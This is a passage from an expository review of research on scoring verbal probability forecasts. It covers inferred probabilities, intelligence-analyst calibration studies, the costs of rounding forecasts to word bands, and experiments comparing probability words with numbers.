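Most published forecasts contain neither a number nor a range. To score them, researchers have either asked readers what probabilities the text implies or asked writers what probabilities they meant. Both approaches avoid the identification problem because they do not infer the probabilities from the outcomes.

### How the inferred probability method works

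Paul Lehner and three co-authors describe the reader-based approach in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*. An inferred probability is the number a reader assigns to a written forecast based on its text, regardless of the reader's own beliefs. The method has four steps.

1. Researchers list the future events that a document forecasts. They leave out events that depend on a condition, and they keep close to the original wording even where it is vague.
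2. Several readers study the document and write down the probability it gives each event. They may skip an event, for example if they see more than one way to interpret it. The researchers average the answers.
3. Other people, who see neither the document nor the readers' numbers, independently research whether each event happened.
4. The researchers score the averages against the outcomes, as they would score any numerical forecast.

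Lehner and colleagues illustrate the steps with six events from a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq. In the table, the error is the gap between the readers' average and the outcome.

| Event, January 2007 to mid-2009 | Three readers | Average | Two raters | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab groups in Kirkuk violently resist what they see as Kurdish encroachment | 90%, 90%, 85% | 88% | Yes, unknown | 0.12 |
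| Outside actors are not a major driver of violence | 80%, 85%, no answer | 83% | No, unknown | 0.83 |
| Outside actors are not a major driver of stability | 80%, 85%, no answer | 83% | Yes, unknown | 0.17 |
| Syria provides a safe haven for exiled Iraqi Baathists | 90%, 95%, 70% | 85% | Yes, yes | 0.15 |
| Syria does too little to stop foreign jihadists entering Iraq | 90%, 95%, 70% | 85% | Yes, yes | 0.15 |
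| Turkey eliminates a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq | 70%, 30%, 50% | 50% | Yes, no | Not scored |

An event counted as settled if one rater gave an answer and the other did not contradict it. Four of the five settled statements (80 percent) proved true, close to the readers' average of about 85 percent. The mean error of the five is 0.28, although the paper prints 0.33. More than half of the total error comes from one rater's view of what counts as a "major driver" of violence. If that rater had answered yes, the mean error would have been 0.15.

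The example also shows that readers can infer a probability from a sentence that contains no probability word. In the passages that Lehner and colleagues quote, only the sentence about outside actors contains one ("not likely"). The estimate says flatly that Syria "continues to provide safe haven," and readers put the probability of that at 70 to 95 percent. About Turkey, it says only that the government was determined to eliminate the safe haven. Readers had to infer the chance of success from that, and their answers ranged from 30 to 70 percent, a disagreement that no table translating probability words into numbers could have settled.

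### Good calibration with large errors

Lehner and colleagues applied the method to 14 documents: nine forecasts from Stratfor, a company that sells geopolitical analysis, three from the defense publisher Jane's, and the key judgments of two National Intelligence Estimates. These yielded 237 events. Three readers with long experience in intelligence or policy read all the documents, and three more read the two estimates.

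The three main readers agreed fairly well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.702 on the 201 events they all answered. This is roughly the share of the variation in the numbers that comes from differences between events rather than between readers, so 1 would be perfect agreement. But some readers gave consistently higher numbers than others, with one averaging 61.9 percent and another 71.1. About 61 percent of the events with a settled outcome happened, so the documents would look about right overall if scored with the first reader's numbers, but overconfident by roughly ten points if scored with the second's.

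The raters settled 187 events, of which 115 happened and 72 did not. When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79 percent of the time. The average gap between the inferred probabilities and the observed frequencies was 0.11, which is good calibration for political forecasts. However, the mean absolute error was 0.356, compared with 0.5 for answering 50 percent every time. Even the events that did not happen had an average inferred probability of 52 percent.

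Lehner and colleagues attribute the contrast to what authors choose to publish. In short documents for policymakers, authors leave out obvious forecasts and prefer to write about what will probably happen rather than what probably won't. As a result, 114 of the 187 inferred probabilities lay between 70 and 90 percent. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who publishes only forecasts of 75 percent will miss by 0.25 three times in four and by 0.75 the rest of the time, for a mean absolute error of 0.375. The documents' error of 0.356 is therefore about what good calibration would produce in that range.

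Absolute error is also a poor measure here because it rewards exaggeration. If the same forecaster rounded every 75 percent up to 100, the mean absolute error would fall to 0.25, while the Brier score would worsen from 0.1875 to 0.25. Lehner and colleagues chose absolute error because it is easy to understand, and they do not claim that it is a proper scoring rule.

The preference for writing about likely events also distorts measured discrimination. In the earlier example, Ben gave 80 percent to five claims and 20 percent to five others. If he had stated the second five as negatives, so that "she will win, 20 percent" became "she will not win, 80 percent," all ten claims would be at 80 percent and eight would be true. His Brier score would still be 0.16 and his calibration would still be perfect, but his measured discrimination would drop to zero even though his beliefs had not changed.

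### The test for hindsight

For 11 of the documents, the readers inferred probabilities after the forecast period had ended. If they remembered what had happened, they might have read the successful forecasts as more confident than the text implied, and the failed ones as less confident. Lehner and colleagues checked for this bias using three Stratfor forecasts for 2011, which the readers studied near the start of that year.

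| Stratfor forecasts | Events | Average calibration gap | Difference in average probability between events that happened and events that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read after the period | 59 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Read near its start | 52 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

The forecasts that people read afterward looked slightly worse than the others, whereas hindsight should have made them look better. This is reassuring, though the two groups contain different forecasts. One of the 2011 documents, on Sudan, included 14 events that did not happen, to which readers had given an average probability of 7.5 percent. Clear negative forecasts like these widen the difference in the last column regardless of what readers remember, so they could hide a modest hindsight effect.

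### A less favorable second trial

A later application of the method gave much worse results. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, drew 99 questions from 41 US intelligence reports and asked experienced analysts what probability each report implied. The events happened for only eight of the 24 questions with inferred probabilities around 70 percent and two of the 22 with inferred probabilities around 50 percent.

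The calibration index is the mean squared gap between the probabilities and the observed frequencies, which is the miscalibration part of the Brier score. The index was 0.097, compared with 0.018 for the 14 earlier documents.

One possible cause is how the researchers turned passages into questions. In their fictional example, a report warns that a country will be "more at risk of widespread internal violence." The matching question asks whether two groups will have a confrontation that kills at least 100 people within a week, at least ten on each side, before a fixed date. The warning can be correct even if no clash meets those conditions. But 28 of the questions kept the reports' vaguer language, and their mean error was slightly larger than the precise questions' (0.427 against 0.412), so strict definitions cannot be the whole explanation. Stastny and Lehner found no obvious explanation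 and suspected that the questions were unusually hard.

Stastny and Lehner defend the use of readers' numbers by arguing that if the numbers cluster tightly, their average fairly represents the report's meaning, whatever its authors intended. If the numbers vary widely, they argue, the report contained no meaningful forecast. Of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, 22 had readers whose inferred probabilities differed by 50 percentage points or more. By Stastny and Lehner's standard, the reports may have contained no meaningful forecast for about a quarter of these questions, yet all of them counted toward the reports' accuracy.

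Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objects that the readers were partly reporting their own views. Each reader had to state a personal forecast before reading the report, and these forecasts correlated at 0.52 with the inferred probabilities. The correlation alone does not prove that the readers' own views influenced their readings, because sensible readers and sensible reports will both give high probabilities to likely events. Stastny and Lehner had made a comparison within each question that largely avoids this problem. A reader's personal forecast and inferred probability fell on the same side of the question's average inferred probability 61 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. Stastny and Lehner considered this a small effect.

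Mandel also points out that the reports' apparent accuracy depended heavily on who read them. The five readers' mean Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362. The readers did not all answer the same questions, which may account for part of the difference. The 2012 study was designed more safely in this respect, because the only readers Lehner and colleagues asked for personal forecasts gave them after the inferred ones.

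### Translation through the writer's own scale

Even careful readers may misjudge a writer in a consistent direction. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes two experiments in which people who received verbal forecasts generally read them as closer to 50 percent than the forecasters intended. Suppose a writer means 90 percent by "very likely," readers take it as 80, and 80 of 100 such claims come true. The writer is overconfident but looks perfectly calibrated when scored on the readers' numbers. The good calibration of Lehner's 14 documents could conceal overconfidence of this kind.

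To avoid the problem, a scorer can measure what the words mean to the person who uses them. Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) did this in *Comparing the Calibration and Coherence of Numerical and Verbal Probability Judgments*. In their experiment, 21 people judged 600 statements about geography, demography and history, half of them true and half their false counterparts. The participants gave their confidence as numbers in some sessions and in others as phrases, most of which they had chosen themselves. They also rated how well each of their phrases fit different probabilities. These ratings provided a membership function for each person's phrases, so the researchers could score each phrase at the value it had for its user.

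Wallsten and colleagues found virtually identical overall and component scores for words and numbers. With both, people's judgments of a statement and its opposite added up to about 100 percent. But overconfidence was greater with words, and people answered "50 percent" more often than they used the equivalent phrase.

Budescu and Wallsten suggest that the two differences may be connected. People with only a vague opinion may answer 50 percent when they have to give a number, because nobody can fault that answer whether the statement is true or false. A phrase lets them express a weak leaning. The researchers left out the middle category when they measured overconfidence, so they may have missed some of it in the numerical sessions.

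Whether the scorer uses the peak of a membership function or its weighted average can change whether a forecaster is judged well calibrated. Suppose someone rates how well "very good chance" fits different probabilities, with 1 meaning a perfect fit, and gives 90 percent a 1, 80 percent a 0.8, 70 percent a 0.6 and 60 percent a 0.4. The peak is 90 percent, but the weighted average is about 79 percent. If 80 percent of the person's "very good chance" claims are true, the person is overconfident by ten points when scored by the peak but well calibrated when scored by the average.

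The experiment shows that forecasts can be scored fairly even when people mean different things by the same words. But the method requires the writer to complete a long rating task, so it is unsuitable for most published arguments.

### Forecasts with the analysts' own numbers

It is simpler to have writers record a number when they choose the word. Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organizations do not track how accurate their forecasts are. However, one division of the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat recorded numbers from 2005 to 2011. Its 15 analysts on the Middle East and Africa put them beside the verbal forecasts in internal drafts, as in "very unlikely [1/10]," but the finished reports included only the words.

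*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 of these forecasts. The Brier score was 0.074, of which miscalibration contributed 0.016 and refinement the other 0.058. The forecast was on the correct side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. The main fault was underconfidence, since likely events happened more often than the analysts' numbers implied and unlikely ones less often. The analysts were more underconfident about harder questions and ones that mattered more to policymakers, which Mandel and Barnes attribute to professional caution.

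They found that moving each number to a more extreme point on the scale, for instance from 75 to 90 percent and from 90 to 100, would have cut the typical calibration gap from 12.7 points to 4.6. They chose these changes using the same forecasts they tested them on, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones. The scale may also have caused some of the underconfidence. It had nine values, with nothing between 90 and 100 percent, so an analyst who believed 97 percent had to write 90 or 100.

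These numbers are closer to intended probabilities than a reader's guess would be, but they do not reflect only what an analyst believed. Managers reviewed the forecasts, and the division gave no number to those with words such as "could" or "might," which it considered too imprecise. An analyst who wrote "could" may well have had a probability in mind, so the numbers seem to depend on the wording as well as the analyst's belief.

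The scores also don't measure what policymakers understood, since policymakers saw only the words. If they read those words as closer to 50 percent than the analysts meant, as receivers did in the experiments, the forecasts as they understood them were even more underconfident than the scores suggest.

### Vague events and unclear outcomes

A forecast can be ambiguous even when readers agree on the probability it expresses. In 2006 Stratfor wrote that the crisis over Iran's nuclear program would "likely" end with Tehran "backing down." Readers could agree that "likely" meant 70 percent and still not know whether a negotiated settlement would count as backing down.

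Budescu and Wallsten call an event precise if every possible outcome either is or is not an instance of it. A noon temperature above 75°F is a precise event, and a warm noon is a vague one. They regard "a 70% chance that the temperature at noon will be warm" as meaningless, because a probability cannot be more precise than the event it describes. Replacing the probability word with a number is therefore not enough if the event is still vague.

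Some forecasters defended vague descriptions of events, telling Lehner and colleagues that strict definitions would keep them from saying what they meant. For example, "backing down" conveys that Iran would accept less than it wanted, which a list of treaty terms might not capture. This defense is reasonable for a writer who wants to explain a situation, but vague wording leaves the scorer to decide what the claim was.

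Lehner and colleagues tried to correct for raters' mistakes about whether events happened. If two raters are equally accurate and make errors independently, 79 percent agreement implies that each is right about 88 percent of the time. Such errors pull observed frequencies toward 50 percent. If 75 percent of events happen and raters are right 90 percent of the time, they will record 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent, as having happened. Reversing this calculation changed the results little. Among events with an inferred probability of about 90 percent, for example, the estimated share that happened rose from 80.4 to 84.2 percent.

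The correction assumes that each question the raters answer has a right answer. Two raters who disagree about whether Iraq's neighbors were a "major driver" of violence there may know the same facts but set different thresholds for "major". Raters may also agree because they share a reading the author never intended, and the calculation would count their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

Leaving unclear cases out can bias the score as well. Suppose a writer gives 100 vaguely described events an 80 percent chance each, and 80 of them happen, so the writer is perfectly calibrated. Raters may find it easier to confirm that such an event happened than that it did not. Suppose they settle 72 of the 80 that happened but only 10 of the 20 that did not. Then 72 of the 82 settled events, or 88 percent, happened, and the writer will look underconfident.

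A large share of the forecasts in these studies could not be scored. Lehner and colleagues could not determine the outcomes of 50 of their 237 events. The Canadian division made 2,315 unconditional forecasts, but about 16 percent had no numerical probability, and about 20 percent of the rest had ambiguous outcomes. Mandel and Barnes therefore scored about two-thirds of them.

They checked whether the missing cases mattered. Counting unclear outcomes as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, depending on the evidence, raised the Brier score from 0.074 to 0.090. Assigning 50 percent to the forecasts without numbers raised it to 0.097. Both scores are still good, but the checks are lenient, because when an outcome counts as 0.5, even a completely certain forecast scores only 0.25, the same as a 50 percent forecast scores when the outcome is clear.

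### What authors leave out

Authors decide which forecasts to publish and how to word them, and both choices affect the score. If they omit forecasts only because the probabilities are too close to 0 or 100 percent, the calibration of the rest should not suffer. Lehner and colleagues rely on this when they treat calibration as the most informative of their measures. But authors may also leave out claims they privately doubt, or word those claims so vaguely that nobody can score them.

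Suppose a calibrated writer makes 50 forecasts at 90 percent and 50 at 60 percent, which together have an expected Brier score of 0.165. If the writer uses "could" for all the 60 percent forecasts and the scorer skips forecasts that use that word, the expected score improves to 0.09, so the writer appears more accurate despite giving readers less information.

Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and could translate the wording of only 2,013 into numbers. Those 2,013 were very well calibrated, though again underconfident. The other 1,609, or 44 percent, could not be scored individually. Mandel and Barnes report that the full set would still do much better than guesswork if every untranslated forecast counted as 50 percent. This makes it unlikely that the analysts only appeared skilled because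 the vague forecasts were left out, but it does not show what any of those forecasts meant.

The 1993 experiment avoided both problems because the researchers chose the statements and each had a definite answer. Its near-equal scores for words and numbers therefore apply to clear questions that the forecaster did not choose. Someone who used a writer's personal scale to score a published essay would still face vague events and missing claims.

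### Which probability to score

Inferred probabilities measure how readers understood a forecast. A writer's personal scale and the Canadian analysts' numbers come closer to what the writers intended. Evaluating or training a forecaster requires the intended probability, because otherwise someone with good judgment who uses probability words in an unusual way may get a bad score.

The received probability is the better choice for judging a published argument, because readers can act only on what they take from the text. An author who believes an event is 60 percent likely and writes "almost certain" has misled them, even if the evidence supports 60 percent. A critic can also collect readers' interpretations without the author's help, preferably from several people who resemble the intended audience and have not yet stated their own views on the question.

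The critic should keep each reader's number as well as the average. Suppose the evidence supports 60 percent. If ten readers take the author's wording to mean between 70 and 90 percent, the claim is too strong on every reading. If their numbers run from 45 to 85 percent, the claim is too strong on some readings and too weak on others, so the critic can fairly call it unclear but not overconfident.

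## Comparisons of words with numbers in human judgment

A critic who collects readers' interpretations of a probability word reconstructs a number that the author could have supplied. An author who supplies the number can distinguish 60 percent from 75, both of which ICD 203 calls "likely", and readers don't have to guess what the word means. These benefits are separate, and most studies that compare words with numbers measure only one of them.

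### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues measured the value of finer distinctions by making numerical forecasts less precise. Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The 1,832 people in the data set made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed.

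Friedman and colleagues sorted the forecasts into two, three or seven categories and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category. The two-category version represents phrases such as "we judge," which imply only that a claim is more likely true than false. The three-category version represents low, moderate and high confidence, which many analysts treat as levels of probability. With three equal categories, every forecast from 67 to 100 percent becomes 83.3 percent. They then rescored the forecasts and calculated how much worse the group's Brier score had become on each question.

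The table gives the mean loss, with the median in brackets. "Superforecasters" are the top 2 percent of performers in each tournament year.

| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Two bands | Three bands | Seven equal bands | ICD 203 bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 (0.121) | 31.4% (22.1%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 (0.162) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) |
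| Trained groups | 0.136 (0.100) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 0.8% (0.9%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 (0.032) | 562.0% (141.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

For forecasters as a whole, using the ICD 203 bands worsened scores by less than 1 percent, while using two categories worsened them by 31 percent on average. A loss of 0.7 percent on a score of 0.153 is roughly 0.001. That is less than the 0.0033 calculated earlier for true probabilities spread evenly over the scale, partly because real forecasts are not spread evenly. Nineteen percent were exactly 0 or 100 percent, where the ICD 203 bands are narrowest.

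The averages for superforecasters exaggerate the effect of rounding. After rounding to two categories, every forecast is either 25 or 75 percent, so no score can be worse than 0.5625. A rise of 562 percent from 0.093 would give an impossible score of 0.616, so the figure must be an average of separate percentages for each question. A few questions with near-perfect scores can dominate such an average. For example, a 2 percent forecast for something that does not happen scores 0.0004. Rounded to 25 percent, it scores 0.0625, which is more than 150 times as much, although neither score is bad. The medians are a better guide, and by that measure rounding to the ICD 203 bands worsened superforecasters' scores by 1.7 percent.

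The placement of the boundaries between terms can matter more than the number of terms. Of the two schemes with seven bands, the one with equal bands reduces superforecasters' accuracy far more because it puts 3 percent and 12 percent in the same category. A replacement for ICD 203 with fewer terms would lose the least accuracy if it kept the narrow bands at the ends.

Less skilled forecasters gained little from precision near 0 and 100 percent. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts below 14 or above 86 percent to the midpoints of the equal bands, the whole group's typical score improved by 0.5 percent. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it improved by 7.5 percent, so some of the detail in those extreme forecasts reflected overconfidence.

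Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of categories into which forecasts could be rounded without making scores detectably worse. The average was 6.1 per question, and 42 percent of questions needed more than seven. Superforecasters could use about 11 categories each. These counts partly reflect sample size, since a small loss is easier to detect in someone who has answered many questions. But an hour of training in probability, which the project assigned at random, was associated with about 0.65 more categories per person, while education, numeracy and thinking style made no significant difference. These results suggest that Kent's "poets" can use numerical probabilities without being mathematicians.

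All the participants gave numbers, which the researchers then rounded. The design therefore assumes that every writer follows the bands and every reader takes each word to mean its band's midpoint. Friedman and colleagues explain that they had little choice, because nobody can reliably tell whether an analyst who writes "high confidence" means 70 or 90 percent. Their results show that coarse categories lose little if everyone shares them, but not what happens when people interpret them differently. The earlier estimate of the penalty from readers' disagreement about "likely" was 0.011, about ten times the loss from rounding to the ICD 203 bands.

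### What readers recover from words and numbers

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested whether readers recover the intended probability better from words, numbers or both. They showed 1,202 people in Canada and the United States NATO's translation table, in which "likely" means 60–90 percent and "unlikely" 10–40 percent. Each person then read one analyst's forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Some read that it was "likely" that half would survive, some that there was a "60% - 90%" chance of this, and some saw both the word and the range. Other versions used "unlikely" or described half of the civilians dying. Participants gave their best, lowest and highest estimates of the probability the analyst had in mind.

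| Format | Best estimates in NATO's range | Share of reader's range inside NATO's | Best estimates between 49 and 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 72% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 75% | 6% |

Adding the range helped a lot, as it had in experiments with the US and climate tables. Removing the word did no harm, which was a new finding. Mandel and Irwin conclude that numbers can replace probability words if the aim is to agree on a probability. They also cite an experiment on the side effects of a cancer treatment, in which people overestimated the risk much more when they read "common" with "up to 1 in 10" than when they read the number alone.

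The median reading was close to 50 percent for both "likely" and "unlikely" when the forecast used only words, even though people in surveys usually put "unlikely" near 20 percent. The forecast may have contributed, because it said that "half" of the civilians would survive or die, and a reader with no other number could have copied that one. About 11 percent of the word-only group answered 50 percent and gave almost no range around it. These people were no less numerate than the others, but Mandel and Irwin suspect that they couldn't connect the word to any number. When the researchers left out everyone who had answered about 50 percent, words still produced less agreement than numbers.

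### Arithmetic with words

Readers often have to combine probabilities, as when an argument depends on several premises. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* (Mandel, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which people were asked to average and multiply sets of four probabilities. Some participants received words such as "likely" and others single numbers such as 0.75. Those given numbers were more accurate and more consistent, whether or not they were intelligence analysts and whether or not they had a calculator. This was partly because they were more likely to calculate in their heads instead of guessing.

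The fourth experiment added ranges such as "0.70 to 0.80," which were no better than words. Printed ranges are therefore of limited use in a long argument, where the reader still has to multiply the lower and upper ends separately. An author who wants to keep the ranges could help by also stating the combined probability.

People also combine matching forecasts differently when they are given in words rather than numbers. *Numbers average up but words pile on* (2019) gives the example of two travel websites that both forecast a rise in ticket prices. If each puts the chance at 60 percent, people typically average the two and stay at 60. If each calls a rise "likely," people conclude that it is "very likely," much as they did when two advisers gave matching opinions on share prices.

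Neither averaging two forecasts nor treating the second as added support for the first is right in every case. If both sites use the same data, the second forecast adds no information and the answer should stay at 60 percent. If their evidence is independent and a rise had a 50 percent chance beforehand, each forecast multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the combined odds are 2.25 to 1, or about 69 percent. The average of 60 percent is then too low, but "very likely" is too high if it has its ICD 203 meaning of 80–95 percent. Numerical forecasts make this calculation possible, but the reader also has to know what evidence they are based on.

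### The false-precision objection

Opponents of numbers in intelligence reports argue that numbers suggest knowledge the analyst does not have. Mark Lowenthal, in a widely used textbook that Friedman and colleagues quote, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction." The US National Intelligence Council explained in a 2007 estimate on Iraq that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend."

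The rounding study answers Lowenthal's question almost directly, because 60 and 70 percent fall in the same one of its seven equal bands, from 57 to 71 percent. Replacing every forecast in that band with the band's midpoint made scores about 2 percent worse for forecasters as a whole and 7 percent worse on average for superforecasters. The distinction between 60 and 70 percent therefore carries some information, but not much for a typical forecaster.

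Rounding forecasts cannot test how readers respond, which is the National Intelligence Council's concern. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this with 407 national security officials at two advanced military education programs and an online sample of 1,458 people. The officials were mostly military officers at about the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel. Participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, and in the main samples also about a drone strike and aid to local forces. They saw the probabilities either as words or as percentages, then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information on seven-point scales.

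If numbers created an illusion of rigor, they should have made people readier to act. They did not do so in any sample:

- Among 208 officials who judged all three proposals, average support for acting was 0.10 points lower with numbers, a difference that could easily be chance.
- Among 199 officials who judged only the hostage rescue, support fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.
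- In the online sample, support for acting was 0.45 points lower with numbers.

Using numbers instead of words lowered support most in the scenarios with middling odds. If numbers had simply amplified what the forecast implied, support would have risen when the odds looked good and fallen most when they looked bad.

People who saw words may have been more willing to act because they thought they were reading about a better plan, so the result does not show that numbers make people more careful. The researchers converted "likely" to 65 percent, "very likely" to 80 and "unlikely" to 35. In the middling hostage scenario, those numbers give a 52 percent chance that the hostages are at the site and that soldiers can free them (0.65 × 0.80). With typical survey readings of 75 percent for "likely" and 84 for "very likely," the chance would be 63 percent, and the risk to civilians would be about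 20 percent instead of 35.

Another experiment, in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), gives the objection some support. People read messages that expressed uncertainty about a present-day statistic in words or in numbers, or they read a control version. They rated the verbal version as more uncertain (4.54) than the numerical one (3.70), which they rated no differently from the control (3.72). The pattern was similar but weaker for uncertainty about the future. Stating uncertainty in numbers may fail to make readers feel uncertain. This result is compatible with the officials' answers, because a reader can feel surer without being more ready to act.

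### Overconfidence when people write numbers

Giving a number can also affect the person who gives it. In another experiment by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, officials and online participants judged the chances that statements about foreign affairs were true, for example that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some had to give percentages, and others chose from seven probability terms. To compare the two groups fairly, the researchers sorted the percentages into the same seven categories and assigned a single value to all the answers in each category, whether words or percentages.

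The people who used numbers had worse Brier scores than those who used words, by 14 percent among officials and 11 percent among online participants, mainly because they chose extreme values more often. The estimates of officials who used percentages were on average 26 points away from 50 percent, compared with 19 points for those who used words.

The size of this gap depends on the values the researchers assigned to the words. It shrank to 6 percent among officials with the average readings that Mosteller and Youtz collected, and was 8 percent with the ICD 203 bands. People who keep "remote" for the very smallest chances will use it less often than its official range of 0 to 14 percent suggests. Their verbal answers then look more moderate than they are, so part of the apparent overconfidence with numbers may come from how the words were translated into numbers. In 1993, Wallsten and colleagues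 scored each phrase at its value for the person who used it and found the opposite, with more overconfidence in words.

Nevertheless, the gap stayed statistically significant under every translation, so the objection is better supported than the worry about readers. Among untrained people, the harm from asking for numbers could exceed the benefit of distinctions finer than the ICD 203 bands, which was less than 1 percent. The worst performers accounted for most of the gap, and the better half of participants showed no significant difference. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser expect training to reduce the problem, since the Good Judgment Project's one-hour course reduced overconfidence, but they did not test this on their own participants. The Canadian analysts who recorded numbers for years were underconfident, which suggests that professional practice can remove overconfidence or even reverse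 it.

Teigen also points out that people's intuitive numerical estimates often break the rules of probability, for example when the chances they give to all the possible outcomes do not add up to 100 percent. Such errors are easier to notice in numbers than in words. Under ICD 203, "likely" means at least 55 percent, so a writer who calls three mutually exclusive outcomes "likely" has given them a total probability of at least 165 percent, but fewer readers will notice.

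### Credibility after a miss

Jenkins, Harris and Lark found in 2017 and 2018 that when an event happened despite a forecast that it was improbable, people considered the forecaster more credible if the forecast had been "20%" than if it had been "unlikely." This is evidence against one reason some analysts prefer words, which is that a vague forecast seems easier to defend when it turns out badly.

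Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, suspected this was only part of the pattern, because the earlier experiments had looked only at misses. In their two experiments, with 258 and 601 people, a financial adviser forecast whether a stock would rise substantially. Participants imagined following the advice, learned what happened to the stock, and rated the forecast's accuracy, the adviser's share of the credit or blame, and their future trust in the adviser.

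| Forecast | Stock rose | Stock fell |
|---|---|---|
| Low ("unlikely," or 20–25%) | Numbers more credible | Words more credible |
| High ("likely," or 70–75%) | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Collins and Mandel explain the pattern by whether each phrase suggests buying the stock. "Unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, so the adviser gets more credit if the stock falls and more blame if it rises. "A 20% chance" still draws attention to the possible gain, so the advice is less clear and the adviser gets less credit or blame for the outcome. At high probabilities, both words and numbers suggest buying.

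These results do not show that using numbers protects a forecaster's reputation overall. If a well-calibrated adviser gives many stocks a 20 percent chance of rising, four out of five will not rise, and in those cases the adviser gets more credit for using words. In the first experiment, words had an advantage of 0.80 standard deviations after a correct low forecast, while numbers had an advantage of 0.96 after a miss. Weighted by how often each case would occur, the overall advantage goes to words. Real reputations may form differently, since a memorable failure can outweigh many unremarkable successes.

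Participants given numerical forecasts did not score them carefully either. Credibility was related to the numerical error of the forecast, but the relation disappeared once Collins and Mandel took into account whether the implied advice had been clear and had turned out well. This test is weak in the numerical condition because the forecasts were all 25 or 75 percent, so only two sizes of error were possible. But the result fits the simpler observation that people judge an adviser by whether the advice worked. Collins and Mandel recommend giving the forecast in numbers and arguing for the recommendation separately.

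### Who prefers words

Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, note that organizations in several fields, including intelligence, communicate uncertain judgments in words instead of numbers. This happens even in fields with data. Mandel and Irwin cite a study of US National Weather Service tweets in which 99.9 percent of the probabilistic forecasts used words.

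Several studies have found that people on average prefer to express probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. Words are easier to produce, and a writer who uses them is harder to prove wrong. Readers who have to make a decision want to know how large the risk is. The writer's preference is reasonable in casual speech, where ease may matter more than precision, but it is a poor guide to what readers need from a published argument.

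Writers also defend words as a help to people who are bad with numbers. Mandel and Irwin found that participants with weaker numeracy or weaker verbal reasoning agreed less well with NATO's table, and they take this as a reason to doubt that such tables help less numerate readers. However, they calculated these correlations across all the formats together, so the result does not show which format is best for those readers.

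### Loose readings of numbers

Numbers can be ambiguous too. Mandel and Irwin point out that a reader may take "70 percent" to mean exactly, at least, at most or roughly 70 percent. Suppose a writer means exactly 70 percent, but a reader takes it as a minimum and settles on 85, the midpoint between 70 and 100. If 70 percent of such claims come true, the reader will think the writer overconfident by 15 points. This misreading is as large as many in the surveys of "likely," but the writer can prevent it by adding "about" or "at least."

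Numerical ranges leave more room for interpretation than single numbers, because a reader can treat every value in a range as equally plausible or favor one end. Mandel and Irwin cite research in which people tended to favor the end that suited their existing views. Giving a best estimate along with the range reduced the differences between readers. The figure 50 percent is also ambiguous, because some people use it to mean an even chance and others to mean they have no idea.

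In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, about 30 percent of people who saw a numerical range gave a best estimate outside it. Some of this was probably carelessness, since 19 percent of all participants gave a best estimate outside the range set by their own lowest and highest figures. Numbers reduce disagreement between writers and readers, but a scorer can't assume that every reader has understood them as written.

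### Numbers in US intelligence practice

US agencies have funded much of the evidence in favor of numbers but have not made numbers the normal way to express a judgment. In a 2015 memorandum quoted by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, the Defense Intelligence Agency said that it "does not condone" percentages for likelihood in its products. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that the agencies have struggled to work crowdsourced forecasts into their analysis.

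Perry World House (2022), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed current and former national security officials, among others, about how to use probability forecasts. Its first recommendation is to state forecasts as explicit percentages. It also recommends hosting a forecasting platform in a central office such as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, providing some context for the combined forecasts, and issuing guidelines that make probabilities part of analysts' ordinary methods.

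*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, RAND, May 2026) takes a more cautious approach. It presents forecasting as a supporting discipline that supplements rather than replaces established methods such as scenario planning. It proposes that analysts borrow forecasting's ways of framing questions and quantifying uncertainty within the existing directives. Agencies could then adopt numbers more easily, but the ICD 203 terms would presumably remain, so readers who saw only the words would still have to interpret them.

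## Tests of how language models read and write probability words

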